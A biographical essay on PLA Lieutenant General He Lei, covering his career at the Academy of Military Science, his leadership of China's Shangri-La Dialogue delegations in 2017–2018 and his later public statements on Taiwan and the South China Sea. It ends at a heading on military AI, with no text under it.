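# He Lei: his career in the Chinese military, his public role and his statements on military AI

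## He Lei's career in the PLA and at the Academy of Military Science

He Lei (何雷, born in June 1955) is a lieutenant general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. He Lei was a vice-president of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's highest research institute, from December 2013 to October 2018. In 2017 and 2018 he led China's delegations to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly meeting of defence ministers and officials in Singapore. Since leaving office he has continued to comment publicly, mostly on Taiwan, the United States and security in Asia, and sometimes on the military use of artificial intelligence.

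He Lei is one of the few PLA generals who talk to reporters year after year. In *PLA wants to join hands with US for better bilateral ties*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, Zhao (2024) describes him as an officer who "often speaks for China at international conferences". Foreign newspapers and analysts therefore read his statements for signs of what the PLA's leaders think. How reliable those signs are depends partly on his position in the hierarchy at the time.

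### From the ranks to a vice-presidency

He Lei comes from a military family with roots in Sichuan. He was born in Luoyang, in the central province of Henan, and enlisted in 1968, at the age of 12 or 13. Enlistment that young was irregular but not rare during the Cultural Revolution, when schools had closed and officers could find places in the ranks for their children. He served in the Beijing Military Region with the 38th Group Army, which guarded the approaches to the capital. Military regions were the PLA's territorial commands until a reform in 2016 replaced them with five theatre commands.

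At the end of 1990 he moved to the Academy, where he stayed for more than 22 years, about as long as he had spent with the troops. He also studied at the PLA's National Defence University and the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. In July 2009, while at the Academy, he became a major general, the lowest of the PLA's three ranks of general.

In July 2013 He Lei became deputy commander of the Lanzhou Military Region in the north-west, whose territory included Xinjiang. Five months later he returned to the Academy in Beijing as vice-president. In the PLA, the grade of an officer's post counts for more than his rank. A deputy commander of a military region and a vice-president of the Academy held the same grade, so his real promotion came with the move to Lanzhou, and the return to Beijing was lateral. He received the matching rank of lieutenant general (*zhongjiang*), above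 major general and below full general, in July 2014.

That He Lei held the Lanzhou command for only five months is no sign of trouble. Huanqiu's *解放军年内第三次人事调整 涉及数十高级将领*, a report on a later reshuffle of dozens of senior officers, quotes the defence ministry's spokesman, Yang Yujun, as saying that the PLA routinely makes such changes every year. Some of the officers in that round moved between military regions and academies, and one of them, Miao Hua, was changing posts for the second time in under six months. The Lanzhou post added a senior command to the record of a career researcher, though it can hardly have given him much practice in commanding.

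The dates of his birth, enlistment and promotions, and the exact months in which he took up and left his posts, all come from a single biographical account. The posts themselves have better support. CCAS's *CHINA-US*, a note from an Indian research centre, also lists the deputy command in Lanzhou. 新民网 (2017), the website of a Shanghai evening newspaper, gives his title as vice-president of the Academy on 4 June 2017. An Associated Press photograph in Inquirer's *China's weapons in Spratlys 'a symbol of sovereignty'* (2018) shows him at a press conference in Beijing on 8 March 2018, and the caption gives the same title. By the autumn of 2020, Shi was calling him a "former vice-president" in *Korean war shows how an underdog China can win in armed conflict*, a report for the South China Morning Post. Independent evidence thus puts his departure between March 2018 and October 2020, which is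 consistent with the usual date of October 2018.

He was also a delegate to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017 and a deputy to the 13th National People's Congress, China's legislature, which first met in March 2018. Both seats are marks of standing, but neither made him a decision-maker. The Party Congress had about 2,300 delegates and the legislature nearly 3,000 deputies, while power in the party lies with the Central Committee and the smaller bodies above it. He Lei did not win a seat on that committee, though Zheng He, the general who headed the Academy in the first half of 2017, did.

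### The Academy and its reorganisation in 2017

According to its published profile, the Academy (军事科学院 in Chinese) is responsible for developing new military theory and defence technology and for finding better ways to organise military research. The state included it in the first group of pilot national think tanks, and the Academy describes itself as a brain trust for the party's central leadership and the Central Military Commission. This advisory role is the main reason a post there is of political interest, since a vice-president works in an institution that writes for the people who command the PLA. Outsiders cannot tell from this role alone which of the Academy's advice those commanders follow, or who gave it.

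For most of its history the Academy worked mainly on theory, including strategy, doctrine and the organisation of forces. In July 2017 the PLA rebuilt the Academy and moved much of the military's technical and medical research into it. This was part of the wider reform that had already abolished the military regions. China's 2019 defence white paper, reproduced in Chinese and English in tjxz.cc's *《新时代的中国国防》白皮书(中英对照双语全文)*, gives the aims of that reform as removing institutional barriers and keeping up with a worldwide revolution in military affairs. Putting theorists and engineers in one institution fits those aims, since people who think about future wars would work beside the people who build the equipment for them.

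The range of the Academy's work today reflects the extent of the merger. It covers strategy, force-building, information systems, weapons technology, engineering, military medicine and chemical defence, and it counts big data and the life sciences among its strongest fields. Its staff includes 25 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and it runs six national key laboratories and three large national research facilities.

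Yang Xuejun, who had headed the PLA's National University of Defence Technology, became president under the new structure in July 2017. Unlike his predecessors, he is a computer scientist and a designer of supercomputers. Yang was the fifth president He Lei served under in less than five years, after Liu Chengjun, Gao Jin, Cai Yingting and Zheng He.

He Lei had risen through the older Academy. His field was almost certainly the theory and institutions of the armed forces, and nothing in his career suggests technical training. This background is relevant to his later statements on artificial intelligence. For the 15 months between Yang's arrival and his own departure, he helped run an institution that was headed by a computer scientist and did a growing share of technical work. He was well placed to hear what the specialists thought, though he was not one himself.

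A 2021 interview with the PLA's news site, 81.cn, about the revised National Defence Law better shows what He Lei knows. He traced the revision from its start in January 2019 to the final vote on 26 December 2020, then explained the main additions, including the defence of China's interests in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum. He had a seat in the legislature whose standing committee passed the law. He knew the clauses and the party decisions behind them well, but nothing in the interview suggests that he helped draft the law.

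The Academy has several vice-presidents, who run it together under the president. The visible part of He Lei's job was representing the Academy. The March 2018 press conference took place alongside the yearly session of the legislature, and he appeared before foreign ministers and officers at the Singapore meetings. He shared this role with others from the Academy. Yao Yunzhu, a former head of its centre for China–US defence relations, also spoke at the 2017 meeting, 新民网 reported.

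The PLA also has its own venue for such encounters, the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, China's international defence conference. According to Zhao, the China Institute for International Strategic Studies co-organises it with the China Association for Military Science. The association is a learned society attached to the Academy, so it is nearly accurate to call the Academy itself a co-organiser.

He Lei described the forum's growth in an interview for Global Times' *If China is forced to resolve the Taiwan question* (2023). The first meeting, 17 years earlier, drew 24 scholars from 14 countries. From the fifth onwards, each meeting drew official delegations from more than 50 countries and international organisations. He said the forum had a distinctly Chinese character but was not intended to compete with the Singapore meeting or replace it. According to CGTN's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2023),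 an interview on China's state television, more than 90 countries and organisations took part in the tenth forum, in October 2023. He Lei attended in 2023 and 2024, five and six years after he had left the Academy's leadership.

### Retired, or only out of office

Accounts of his standing since 2018 do not agree. The PLA's own press calls him only the Academy's "former vice-president" (*yuan fuyuanzhang*). 81.cn did so in January 2021, as did 潘 (2022) in *坚决维护国家安全和社会稳定*, an interview about national security. State television also uses this title, most recently in CGTN's *Lt. Gen. He Lei* (2025), although the transcript in CGTN's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2024) labels his answers "PLA Academy of Military Sciences", as if he still worked there. South China Morning Post's *Taiwan can suggest how to govern it after unifying with mainland China* calls him a "PLA strategist". Of these sources,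 only Zhao, writing for a state newspaper in 2024, calls him retired, once in the headline and twice in the text.

The Washington Examiner's *Chinese general says Korean War shows how to defeat America* goes furthest in the other direction. It wrongly treats He Lei as a serving executive of the Academy, responsible in his "present assignment" for training officers and developing strategy, and concludes that his words influence the Central Military Commission. Shi, reporting on the same Korean War article, described him as a former vice-president. The job description is also doubtful, since the Academy mainly does research and the National Defence University educates senior commanders. Since he had left his post, the claim of influence loses most of its support. He may still have had senior friends and readers, but he no longer held a position that involved routinely advising his superiors.

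He Lei's age suggests that he has retired from the military. Chinese law set 63 as the upper age limit for officers in deputy posts at the level of a military region, which was his grade. He turned 63 in June 2018 and left the Academy four months later. He still uses the title "lieutenant general", but this does not show whether he is still serving, because Chinese officers keep their rank when they leave the service, formally with the word "retired" in front of it.

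The silence of the PLA's press is also only weak evidence against retirement, because the PLA does not always announce such things promptly. In the earlier reshuffle, Huanqiu reported that the political commissar of China's missile force had left active service on reaching the age limit for his own grade, and added that official media had not yet confirmed it. Most likely, He Lei retired in the ordinary way in 2018, and newspapers and broadcasters have since used whichever description suited them. The legislative term in which he held a seat ran until March 2023, so leaving the Academy would not necessarily have ended his public duties at once.

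Until October 2018 He Lei held an office, and at the Singapore meetings he also had a mandate from the Chinese side. Since then he has had neither, though Chinese state media still seek him out. In both periods his career is good evidence that he knew official policy first-hand and had the training to explain it, but poor evidence of his own views. When 潘 asked him in the 2022 interview which national security achievements since 2012 stood out to him, he answered in the first person and named four: the creation of the Central National Security Commission, Xi's overall concept of national security, the first written national security strategy, and the National Security Law. All four are official acts or doctrines of the leadership he had served.

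## Head of the Chinese delegation at the Shangri-La Dialogue, 2017 and 2018

The Shangri-La Dialogue is named after the Singapore hotel where the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute based in London, has held it since 2002. Twelve ministers came to the first meeting. By 2018 there were forty, most of them defence ministers, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The New Indo-Pacific Command and the Shangri La Dialogue* (2018). Ministers give speeches on the record, take questions from the floor and meet privately between sessions. The meeting attracts interest largely because it brings senior American and Chinese officials together.

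### A lower-ranking delegation than usual

Many governments send a defence minister, so people notice when China sends someone else. *Why didn't China send higher-ranking officials to attend 22nd Shangri-La Dialogue?* (Guo, 2025), an explainer in the state newspaper Global Times, lists the heads of delegation since 2007. China has attended every meeting since that year. In 2026, it sent a low-profile group of PLA "experts and scholars", according to Fu and Kok's Reuters report, *‘Where is China’ ask delegates at Asian defence forum*.

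| Year | Head of the Chinese delegation |
|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | Deputy chiefs of the PLA's general staff |
| 2011 | Defence minister Liang Guanglie |
| 2012 | Ren Haiquan, a vice-president of the Academy of Military Science |
| 2013–2016 | Deputy chiefs of staff, with Admiral Sun Jianguo in 2015 and 2016 |
| 2017–2018 | He Lei |
| 2019 | Defence minister Wei Fenghe |
| 2020–2021 | No meeting, because of the pandemic |
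| 2022–2024 | The defence minister of the day |
| 2025 | Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng of the National Defence University |
| 2026 | "Experts and scholars" of the PLA |

He Lei was a step down from Sun, more because of his post than his rank. Sun was a full admiral, but the deputy chiefs who came in 2013 and 2014 were lieutenant generals like He Lei, according to The Diplomat's *Why Is China Downgrading Participation in the Shangri-La Dialogue?* (2017). A deputy chief belongs to the staff that helps the Central Military Commission run the PLA. AMTI's *CogitAsia Leaderboard* (2015), a profile of Sun from an American maritime research project, places that post at the same level as the commander of a military region. That was a grade above He Lei's post at the Academy.

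The difference affected what each man could do in Singapore. Sun addressed the plenary in 2016 and held 17 meetings with senior defence officials, seven of them from South-East Asian countries, according to *Top navy officer takes firm line on dispute* (Zhang, 2016). Wei also addressed the plenary in 2019. On the same trip, he and Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, agreed to revise a 2008 defence agreement, according to the Singapore defence ministry's statement *Singapore and China to Step Up Defence Cooperation through Enhanced Defence Interactions* (2019). He Lei made his public remarks at press briefings and in a smaller parallel session. In his meetings he reaffirmed existing ties and passed on invitations.

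The Associated Press's *China dispatches low-level official to security conference* (2018) called the choice of He Lei an "apparent attempt to deflect attention" from China's claims to nearly all of the South China Sea. There was a precedent in 2012, when, according to The Diplomat, nobody from the defence ministry led the delegation. Liang had faced a fairly hostile audience the year before, it reported, after Vietnamese and Philippine officials criticised China's conduct at sea. China's government prefers to discuss its maritime disputes with one neighbour at a time. It also has little influence over the agenda in Singapore, but sets the agenda of its own Beijing Xiangshan Forum.

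Chinese officials denied that the rank meant anything. In 2017 the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, attributed it to "work requirements". When the defence ministry named He Lei again in May 2018, it said that China had always valued such dialogues (Zhang, 2018, *PLA general to lead delegation at 2018 Shangri-La Dialogue*). China's attendance record supports this, but the statement did not address the complaint, which was about the delegation's level.

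Hua's explanation is easier to believe for 2017 than for 2018. In 2017 the PLA was in the middle of its reorganisation and a Party Congress was due in the autumn, and China cancelled that year's Xiangshan Forum partly for those reasons. In 2018 the forum went ahead, but He Lei still led the delegation to Singapore. The Diplomat had written that a second low-ranking delegation would clearly signal how much China valued the meeting. The defence minister came in 2019, so if the 2018 delegation was such a signal, it did not hold for long.

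Some commentators thought the choice was deliberate and disagreed about whether it was wise. In *After the Shangri-La Dialogue*, Pham (2017) thought China had given the United States and its allies a platform. Mark Valencia, an adjunct scholar at a South China Sea institute in Haikou, China, replied in a comment on the article that China had no reason to send senior people to a forum it considered hostile, especially when it believed it was winning the contest over the sea.

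The most plausible explanation is that China's leaders wanted the country represented without putting a minister in front of a critical audience. They may also have hoped to keep attention away from the islands, but He Lei's remarks in 2018 drew attention to them.

### The 2017 meeting

After the opening dinner on 2 June 2017, He Lei told reporters that China kept to the path of peaceful development and that all countries, large or small, should be equal. *Senior Chinese military official calls for jointly safeguarding Asia-Pacific security* (Han, 2017) reports that he also praised Xi Jinping's proposals for a new type of international relations. He Lei criticized the dinner's speaker, the Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull, who had talked about North Korea and regional rules. He Lei said Turnbull had ignored the root of the Korean problem, which was distrust between North Korea and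 the United States. He added that international rules should reflect a general consensus and not one group's interpretation.

He also spoke to the American defence secretary, James Mattis, apparently at the reception or the dinner rather than in a formal meeting. According to Han, he said China hoped the United States would keep to what Xi and Donald Trump had worked on earlier that year at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate.

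The next morning Mattis accused China of "indisputable militarization" of artificial islands, according to the U.S. Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Mattis at Shangri-La Dialogue*. He also restated the American commitment to Taiwan's defence, which in practice means selling it arms. Pham writes that the Chinese delegation responded at a briefing, where it repeated its established positions on Taiwan, North Korea and the South China Sea and complained of being singled out.

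He Lei said that ships could move freely through the South China Sea, but that China strongly opposed warships and military aircraft carrying out close reconnaissance in Chinese territory. As background, Gong (2017) reports in *Chinese military official* that on 25 May the American destroyer USS Dewey had sailed within 12 nautical miles of Mischief Reef, one of the reefs in the Spratly Islands on which China has built. A country's territorial sea is 12 nautical miles wide, so the voyage was a deliberate refusal to treat the reef as Chinese land.

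He Lei's meeting with Ng on the opening day was friendlier. *Singapore and China Reaffirm Defence Ties on Sidelines of 16th Shangri-La Dialogue* (2017), the host ministry's account, reports that the two men reaffirmed a set of understandings from 2014 and agreed to strengthen defence cooperation. It also reports that He Lei, as secretary-general of the Xiangshan Forum's secretariat, invited Ng to the 2018 forum.

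Ng accepted when they met again a year later, on 1 June 2018. *Inaugural ASEAN-China Maritime Exercise Enhances Confidence and Practical Cooperation* (2018) reports that they also welcomed the first naval exercise between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations that day. Neither statement mentions a disagreement. The ministry's note on Sun's visit, *China and Singapore Reaffirm Warm Defence Ties on Sidelines of 15th Shangri-La Dialogue* (2016), is just as warm but records a "candid and open exchange" on regional security, and diplomats often use "candid" to mean that the two sides argued. Ng may have saved the harder subjects for people with more authority, though statements this short are weak evidence of that.

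### The 2018 exchange over weapons on the islands

On 2 June 2018 Mattis gave more detail than he had the year before, listing anti-ship missiles, surface-to-air missiles, electronic jammers and the landing of bombers on Woody Island in the Paracels, a second disputed group. He said China had deployed the weapons for "intimidation and coercion", according to the transcript in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Remarks by Secretary Mattis at Plenary Session of the 2018 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2018). He added that arming the Spratlys contradicted an assurance Xi had given at the White House in 2015. In response, the United States had withdrawn the Chinese navy's invitation to that summer's Rim of the Pacific exercise, the world's largest naval exercise.

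He Lei replied within hours. South China Morning Post's *China is putting troops, weapons on South China Sea islands* has him speaking at a press conference, and Inquirer in one of the parallel sessions. The quotations differ enough that he probably made the same case at both. "These weapons are a symbol of Chinese sovereignty," he said in Inquirer's version. AFP's *China general slams 'irresponsible comments' on S. China Sea* (2018) quotes him as saying that China could not accept "irresponsible comments from other countries". His argument went like this:

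1. The islands of the South China Sea are Chinese territory.
2. Any state may station troops and weapons on its own territory.
3. China may therefore station them on the islands.
4. What China does on its own territory is a domestic matter, so foreign criticism of it is interference.

For the second step he compared the outposts to the garrison that Deng Xiaoping decided to send to Hong Kong after Britain handed the city back in 1997. Few governments would dispute the principle, but the comparison supports his argument only if China's title to the islands is as secure as its title to Hong Kong, which no other state claimed after the handover. The first step has to establish that.

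He Lei said that historical records and international law supported China's title and that it was "undisputed". That is wrong in the ordinary sense of the word, since Vietnam, the Philippines, Brunei, Malaysia and Taiwan all have overlapping claims, as VOA noted in its report on the meeting. A tribunal in The Hague had also ruled against part of China's claim in July 2016, in a case the Philippines brought under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries have ratified. It found no legal basis for historic rights to the resources inside the "nine-dash line", which takes in roughly 80 per cent of the sea on Chinese maps.

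The tribunal found that Mischief Reef is naturally under water at high tide and lies in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. A state cannot acquire such a reef as territory, and only the Philippines may authorise construction there. By June 2018 satellite pictures showed Chinese missiles on it, according to South China Morning Post. If the ruling is correct, the first step in He Lei's argument fails for Mischief Reef, and so does his 2017 complaint about the USS Dewey, because the reef has no territorial sea for the ship to enter. The tribunal did not decide who owns features that stand above water, such as Fiery Cross Reef, because the convention does not deal with sovereignty over land. The Paracels were outside the case.

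China took no part in the proceedings and rejects the result. Eurasia Review's *The Shangri-La Dialogue 2016 And The South China Sea* reports that a Chinese rear admiral called the arbitration "illegal and unjust" at the 2016 Dialogue, a month before the decision. The Chinese government argues that the case was really about sovereignty and so lay outside the tribunal's powers. But the convention leaves disputes over a tribunal's jurisdiction to the tribunal itself, and the judges considered the objection and agreed to rule on most of the Philippine claims. Mattis called the ruling binding in his 2017 speech.

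Someone who accepted all four steps could still ask about Xi's assurance, since having a right to do something does not cancel a promise not to do it. He Lei replied that the real "source of militarisation" was American patrols, such as the one by two warships near the Paracels the week before. He also said that the weapons were there to prevent an invasion and that the facilities served civilians and passing ships. This fits the narrow sense in which Chinese leaders had used the word "militarisation". Han reports that in March 2017 the premier, Li Keqiang, denied any intention to militarise the sea while acknowledging "a certain amount of military equipment" on the islands.

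Both the South China Morning Post and the Inquirer treated He Lei's words as China's first acknowledgement of the deployments at an international gathering of this kind. Li had already presented the equipment as protection for navigation, so He Lei's justification was more novel than his admission. He Lei argued that China was entitled to put troops and weapons there in any case.

On Taiwan, he objected to American arms sales and official contacts, and said the PLA had the "determination, confidence and capability" to protect China's territory. Zhao Xiaozhuo, a researcher at the Academy, told the South China Morning Post that this suggested the PLA might be moving closer to considering force. But PLA statements often use the phrase, so it doesn't support his reading by itself, and his comment may have been part of the warning.

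### Whose position he was giving

He Lei said in 2017 that the Chinese representatives would explain their country's foreign policy and its defensive military policy. This role depends little on who holds it. A military expert quoted by Guo said in 2025 that delegates speak for the Chinese military "regardless of rank or title". That year's head of delegation, Hu, called himself "the appointed person today to convey our thinking", according to Breaking Defense's *At Shangri-La, one question dominated* (2025). Seniority does not seem to let delegates speak much more freely, either. Glaser, in *China’s strident words on South China Sea sovereignty are anything but reassuring*, found perhaps one unscripted remark in Sun's 2016 appearance, a comment on how friendly his meetings had been.

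Other Chinese officials also made statements that closely match most of what He Lei said in 2018. The foreign ministry had already called Mattis's remarks "irresponsible" in 2017 and had explained the building work as a way to improve living conditions on the islands. In 2019, Wei told the plenary that a sovereign state had a legitimate right to build on its own territory and that China's defences there were limited and meant for self-defence (Wei, 2019, in *Building Mutual Confidence, Cooperation and Peace*). When a general from a research institute and the defence minister give the same argument a year apart, it is good evidence of Chinese policy. He Lei would have had to say much the same whatever he believed, though he may well have agreed with it.

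He Lei's remarks included a few details with no obvious match in what the others said. He made the comparison with Hong Kong, told his audience that he had personally seen the construction on the islands, and suggested that they go and look for themselves.

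## Public commentary after leaving office

The latest of He Lei's known public comments since October 2018 date from July 2026. He made many of these comments at the defence forums in Singapore and Beijing that he used to attend as an official.

### Taiwan and the Korean War, 2018–2020

In November 2018, a month after leaving the Academy, He Lei told an interviewer he hoped the next generation would not go grey waiting for unification with Taiwan. The remark put an official position in everyday language. Xi Jinping had told a Taiwanese envoy in 2013 that the two sides could not hand their political differences down from one generation to the next, though neither man set a date for unification.

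He Lei was much harsher on 9 January 2019, at a meeting of the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office. Taiwan News, which is openly hostile to him, reports that he said supporters of independence would be "war criminals" if the PLA had to attack. When reporters asked whether the PLA was preparing to do so, he repeated that China would not renounce the use of force, as Xi had said a week earlier in his *Speech at the Meeting Marking the 40th Anniversary* of a 1979 message to Taiwan. Xi had called independence a dead end but had not threatened its supporters with trial for war crimes.

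The threat has a precedent in the Chinese civil war. In December 1948 the Communists published a list of Nationalist "war criminals" headed by Chiang Kai-shek, who fled to Taiwan a year later. He Lei regards the Taiwan dispute as the unfinished part of that war, so the term may have been a natural choice for him. He used it at a government event, so his hosts probably found it acceptable.

According to CCAS and Shi, He Lei's article on the Korean War appeared in the Global Times on 1 October 2020, China's National Day, in the month of the 70th anniversary of China's entry into the war. He Lei wrote that China should "have the will to fight and the confidence to win". He argued that the United States had isolated, blockaded and encircled the new People's Republic, a danger Mao Zedong had compared to three knives, pointed at China's head from Korea, its waist from Taiwan and its feet from Vietnam.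 In his account, China fought in Korea to stop this, and afterwards the United States "no longer dared" to try to invade.

That conclusion is weaker than the rest because it holds only if the United States would otherwise have invaded. President Harry Truman tried to confine the war to Korea, and in 1951 he dismissed his commander, Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to extend it to China. In October 1950 American troops were advancing towards the Chinese border, and China's leaders could not have known that Truman would prevail. Their fear helps to justify the decision to fight, but it isn't evidence that the war deterred an invasion. He Lei also wrote that the United States had "occupied the island of Taiwan", but Truman had sent a fleet into the Taiwan Strait.

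The Washington Examiner read his point about American troops near the Yalu, the river between China and Korea, as a hint about American troops in Taiwan. This reading is plausible, given Mao's three knives. Shi counted the article among "hardline anti-American comments by hawkish Chinese figures".

Three weeks later, however, Xi used similar language. In his anniversary speech, published in English as *Honor Our Victory in the War to Resist US Aggression* (2025), he blamed the war on "imperialist aggressors". China Daily's bilingual list of the speech's main points, *习近平在纪念中国人民志愿军抗美援朝出国作战70周年大会上的讲话要点* (2020), includes the line that invaders must be addressed "in the language they know". China had reopened its national memorial to the war in September, so He Lei's article was probably an early part of the official commemoration.

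### Explaining official texts to the PLA

He Lei's two interviews in the PLA's own press were much drier. In the first, in January 2021, he told 81.cn that the revised National Defence Law had added "development interests" to the things China's armed forces defend, including in the chapter on mobilisation and war. The phrase might cover trade routes or investments abroad, which could make it a broad ground for mobilising the country. He Lei did not discuss its limits. He said the change met a strategic need and cited a party decision that already used the phrase.

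The second interview appeared on 9 November 2022, shortly after the 20th Party Congress. He Lei told 潘 that the report to the congress had, for the first time, given national security its own chapter, one of fifteen. He took this as a sign that the party now understood the subject more deeply. He said that security makes social stability possible and that stability in turn supports security. He urged the troops to train under realistic conditions, arguing that no other kind of security can exist without military security.

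In the interview, He Lei mentioned neither Taiwan nor the United States by name. Much of it consists of quotations from the congress report, linked by his commentary. It shows what the party wanted officers to study, but includes very little of his own assessment of the risk of war.

### Singapore, June 2023

He Lei returned to the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2023 as an ordinary delegate. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, led the Chinese delegation and had refused to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. According to the South China Morning Post's *Shangri-La Dialogue*, a report on Li's speech, He Lei said the main reason for the refusal was American sanctions on Li. The United States had imposed them in 2018 because the PLA department Li then headed had bought Russian fighter aircraft and missiles. The Chinese government had also said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere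 for talks.

Other meetings partly support He Lei's explanation. Li's predecessor, Wei Fenghe, and his successor, Dong Jun, were not under sanctions, and both met Austin. Wei met him in November 2022, three months after China suspended several military contacts over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Dong met him in Singapore in 2024 but refused another meeting that November because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The sanctions can explain why Li would not meet Austin, but not the wider freeze, which began before he became minister.

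He Lei also explained why Li's speech had criticised "some countries" without naming the United States. He said Li wanted to keep a meeting possible and that a defence minister had to look magnanimous, while the ministry's spokesman had already attacked the United States by name. "It's an art to name or not to name someone," he said. It was useful to have a retired general explain this, because Li could hardly have done so himself without undermining the approach.

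He Lei told the South China Morning Post that "wise people" in Taiwan could suggest how the "one country, two systems" formula should work there. Xi had made the same offer in 2019. He Lei called the dispute a continuation of the civil war and said that the PLA kept the word "liberation" in its name because Taiwan was not yet liberated. Chang Ya-chung, a retired professor in Taipei, argued that if the civil war was still going on, the two sides needed a peace agreement before they could discuss unification, let alone a political system. Andrew Yang, a former Taiwanese defence minister, said the formula had "no market" in Taiwan.

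In CGTN's *He Lei on Taiwan Straits* (2023), He Lei said that China would make military exercises around Taiwan routine. His language was no stronger than that of Defence Minister Li, who said the same weekend that the PLA would defend China's territory "regardless of any cost".

### The "just and legitimate" war

He Lei's best-known remarks on Taiwan date from 29 October 2023, the opening day of the Beijing Xiangshan Forum. He had taken part in a symposium on *The Art of War*, the ancient treatise attributed to Sun Tzu, and built his case on it in an interview with the Global Times:

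1. Sun Tzu puts the "Moral Law", which brings a people into accord with its ruler, first among the five factors that decide a war.
2. He Lei takes this to mean politics: a just cause wins broad support, and soldiers who believe in their cause do not fear death.
3. Unification is just, because Taiwan belongs to China and all Chinese people want unification, including those in Taiwan.
4. If others force China to fight for it, the war will therefore be "just and legitimate", the people will join in, and the PLA will win with the fewest possible casualties.

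He blamed any such war entirely on Taiwan's authorities, separatists and foreign powers, and said China would punish the separatists afterwards.

The third step is the doubtful one, especially under Sun Tzu's principle. If popular support decides wars, the attitude of Taiwan's people matters a great deal. Lu Li-shih, a former instructor at Taiwan's naval academy, had said in June that most Taiwanese saw cross-strait relations as relations between two separate states. Even Wang Hongguang, another retired PLA lieutenant general, acknowledged at a forum in Beijing that young Taiwanese no longer identified as Chinese, the South China Morning Post reported. He Lei could reply that what counts is the support of the whole Chinese nation, in which the islanders are a small minority. That support might sustain the army's morale, but a quick war with few casualties is less plausible if the islanders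 oppose it.

The next day Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, spoke for the leadership. As quoted by The Washington Times (2023), he said that no matter who tried to separate Taiwan from China, the military would "never agree to it". His warning was firm but short, whereas He Lei had described the justice of the war, its outcome and the treatment of the losers.

The two men also differed on relations with the American military. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard, Zhang said China was willing to develop these ties on the basis of "mutual respect". He Lei told CGTN that the relationship was extremely important, but that the United States had to correct its conduct over Taiwan and the South China Sea and guarantee that it would not interfere again. He said military ties could return to normal "only in this way". A little over two weeks later, Xi and President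 Joe Biden agreed to resume high-level military talks without any such public guarantee from the United States. He Lei's conditions were stricter than what China accepted, though he may have meant them as an opening demand.

He Lei did not oppose contact in principle. He told the Global Times that exchanges had continued, citing visits to PLA units by foreign military attachés, including Americans, and a meeting in Fiji that August between a Chinese deputy chief of staff and the American commander in the Pacific. He then mocked Austin for staying away from the forum after asking so often for talks. This was unfair, because China had dismissed Li the week before without naming a successor, so Austin would have had no counterpart to meet.

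### Statements from 2024 to 2026

At the next Xiangshan Forum, in September 2024, He Lei made both conciliatory and threatening statements within about a day. *PLA wants to be 'friend' of US military* (Zhao and Jiang, 2024) reports that he said the Chinese and US armed forces should be friends and partners. He told a group of journalists that included AFP that he hoped the South China Sea would remain "a sea of peace" (Philstar, 2024). He also told them that the PLA would "crush" any foreign encroachment and would lose patience if the United States pushed other countries to the front line. He told CGTN that the Philippines was breaking the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty under which the 2016 tribunal had ruled against China.

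In another interview with CGTN, he said that China opposed nuclear war but had never been afraid of it, and that its nuclear forces used the term "nuclear counterattack" and never "nuclear attack". On Ukraine, he called for no expansion of the battlefield, no escalation and no provocation, as China and Brazil had jointly done in May. Inquirer's *China defense minister calls for ‘negotiation’ to end Ukraine, Gaza wars* (2024) reports that Dong also called negotiation the only solution to both wars, so He Lei's appeals for talks, like his threats, reflected the official position.

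In September 2025 He Lei told Phoenix Television, a Hong Kong broadcaster, that conventional weapons "would be sufficient" if China had to take Taiwan by force, but he also said that China preferred peaceful unification and kept nuclear weapons only for self-defence. National Security Journal's *‘Conventional Weapons Would Be Sufficient’*, which relies on a South China Morning Post account of the interview, presents the remark about conventional weapons as a stark new warning.

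The remark is partly reassuring. Foreign analysts have wondered whether China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first would cover Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory, and He Lei implied that the question would not arise. But he did not explain how conventional forces would cope with an American intervention. That week Dong made the more general official case, telling the forum that Taiwan was an integral part of China, according to *China's defense minister reaffirms PLA's resolve to counter any interference* (Jiang, 2025).

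His latest known statement is *How the Chinese military contributes to and implements the Global Governance Initiative*, a signed article published in the Global Times on 31 July 2026, the day before the PLA's anniversary. The initiative is Xi's 2025 proposal for reforming international institutions. He Lei presents China's defensive policy, nuclear pledge and peacekeeping as contributions to it. He again calls a war for unification "just", but only if China is "compelled" to fight, and he names neither Taiwan nor the United States. He also writes that the Chinese have never bullied another people, although China invaded Vietnam in 1979.

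### Whether he speaks for himself

Shi's label "hawkish" fits He Lei's tone better than his position. Wang took a harder position, joining other speakers in warning that time was running out for peaceful unification. He Lei has repeatedly said that force remains possible, but in these statements he sets no deadline and still prefers peaceful unification. His friendlier remarks do not make him a moderate either, since he attaches conditions to military ties and rejects any outside role in China's disputes.

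Where he goes beyond official statements, he usually describes what would follow if China's warnings failed, including who would stand trial, how the war would go and which weapons would be enough. Some of this may be his own opinion. He introduced his comments on nuclear weapons as "my understanding", and he speaks more freely than a minister can. Yet in the same interviews he says "we" and "our attitude", and in 2023 he called himself "an expert representative of the Chinese military", a description that lets him both give his own opinions and speak for the military.

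His interviewers rarely press him. The same CGTN reporter, Zhao Yunfei, questioned him in 2023 and 2024, and once invited his agreement by starting from the premise that the Philippines was "constantly creating new conflicts". State media also decide which answers to broadcast and whether to invite him back, so the public would be unlikely to hear any disagreement with policy. The answers they do broadcast are good evidence of what the authorities are content for a retired general to say. He is most likely to give less rehearsed answers when reporters from outside state media ask about a particular decision, as the South China Morning Post did in Singapore, though even there he was defending his own delegation.

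## What he has said about military AI, and how he came to the subject

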